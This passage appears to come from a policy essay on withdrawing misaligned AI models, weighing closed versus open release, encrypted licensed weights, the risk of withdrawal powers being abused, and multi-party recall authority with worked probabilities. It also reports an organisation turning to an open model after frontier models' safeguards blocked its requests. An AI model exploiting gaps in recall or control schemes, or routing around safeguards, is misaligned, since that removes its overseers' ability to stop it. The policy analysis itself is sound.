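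| Encrypted weights with 30-day licences | D is 30 days, W is one day, copies then run for 15 days on average, and none leak | 46 |
| Open after 60 days of gradual hosted release | The developer finds the fault on day 30, before publication | 4.5 |

A dominant closed developer can remove most of its disadvantage in exposure without publishing anything, at least for faults it can find in a few weeks. An open developer can do the same only by keeping the model closed during those weeks. If the fault is found after publication, the copies that nobody can stop add to the damage again. Encrypted licences avoid much of this added damage, but the weights are then only partly open.

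### Who controls the controls

Host agreements and licensed hardware could be used to withdraw models for reasons other than misalignment. If every large host drops a model on request, whoever makes the request can put a competitor out of business or remove a model that a government dislikes. MacCarthy reports that some American officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged copying of American ones. A system built to stop misaligned models would have made such restrictions easier to enforce.

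*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes chips that encrypt a model's weights during training, so that nobody can use them outside approved environments unless an oversight body grants a key. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would have regulators decide who may use the most capable systems and would require records of that use. A dominant closed developer already has similar power over its own model, but these schemes could extend such power to everyone's models.

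Users can also be safer when a developer cannot recall a model. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, to investigate the July 2026 attack after safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests.

Dividing the authority to withdraw a model can limit abuse. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests requiring several parties to approve a model's release jointly, and the same could apply to withdrawal. Suppose five organisations share control and any three can stop a model. If each has a 90% chance of responding to a real emergency within a day, the chance that at least three respond is 99%. If each has a 5% chance of agreeing to an improper request, the chance that at least three agree is about 0.1%, while the chance that at least one agrees is 23%. This works only if the five are independent, which they would not be if one government could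 put pressure on them all.

An agreement could also let each host examine the evidence and refuse to withdraw the model. That would make it harder to suppress a sound model, but some hosts might keep a misaligned one running.
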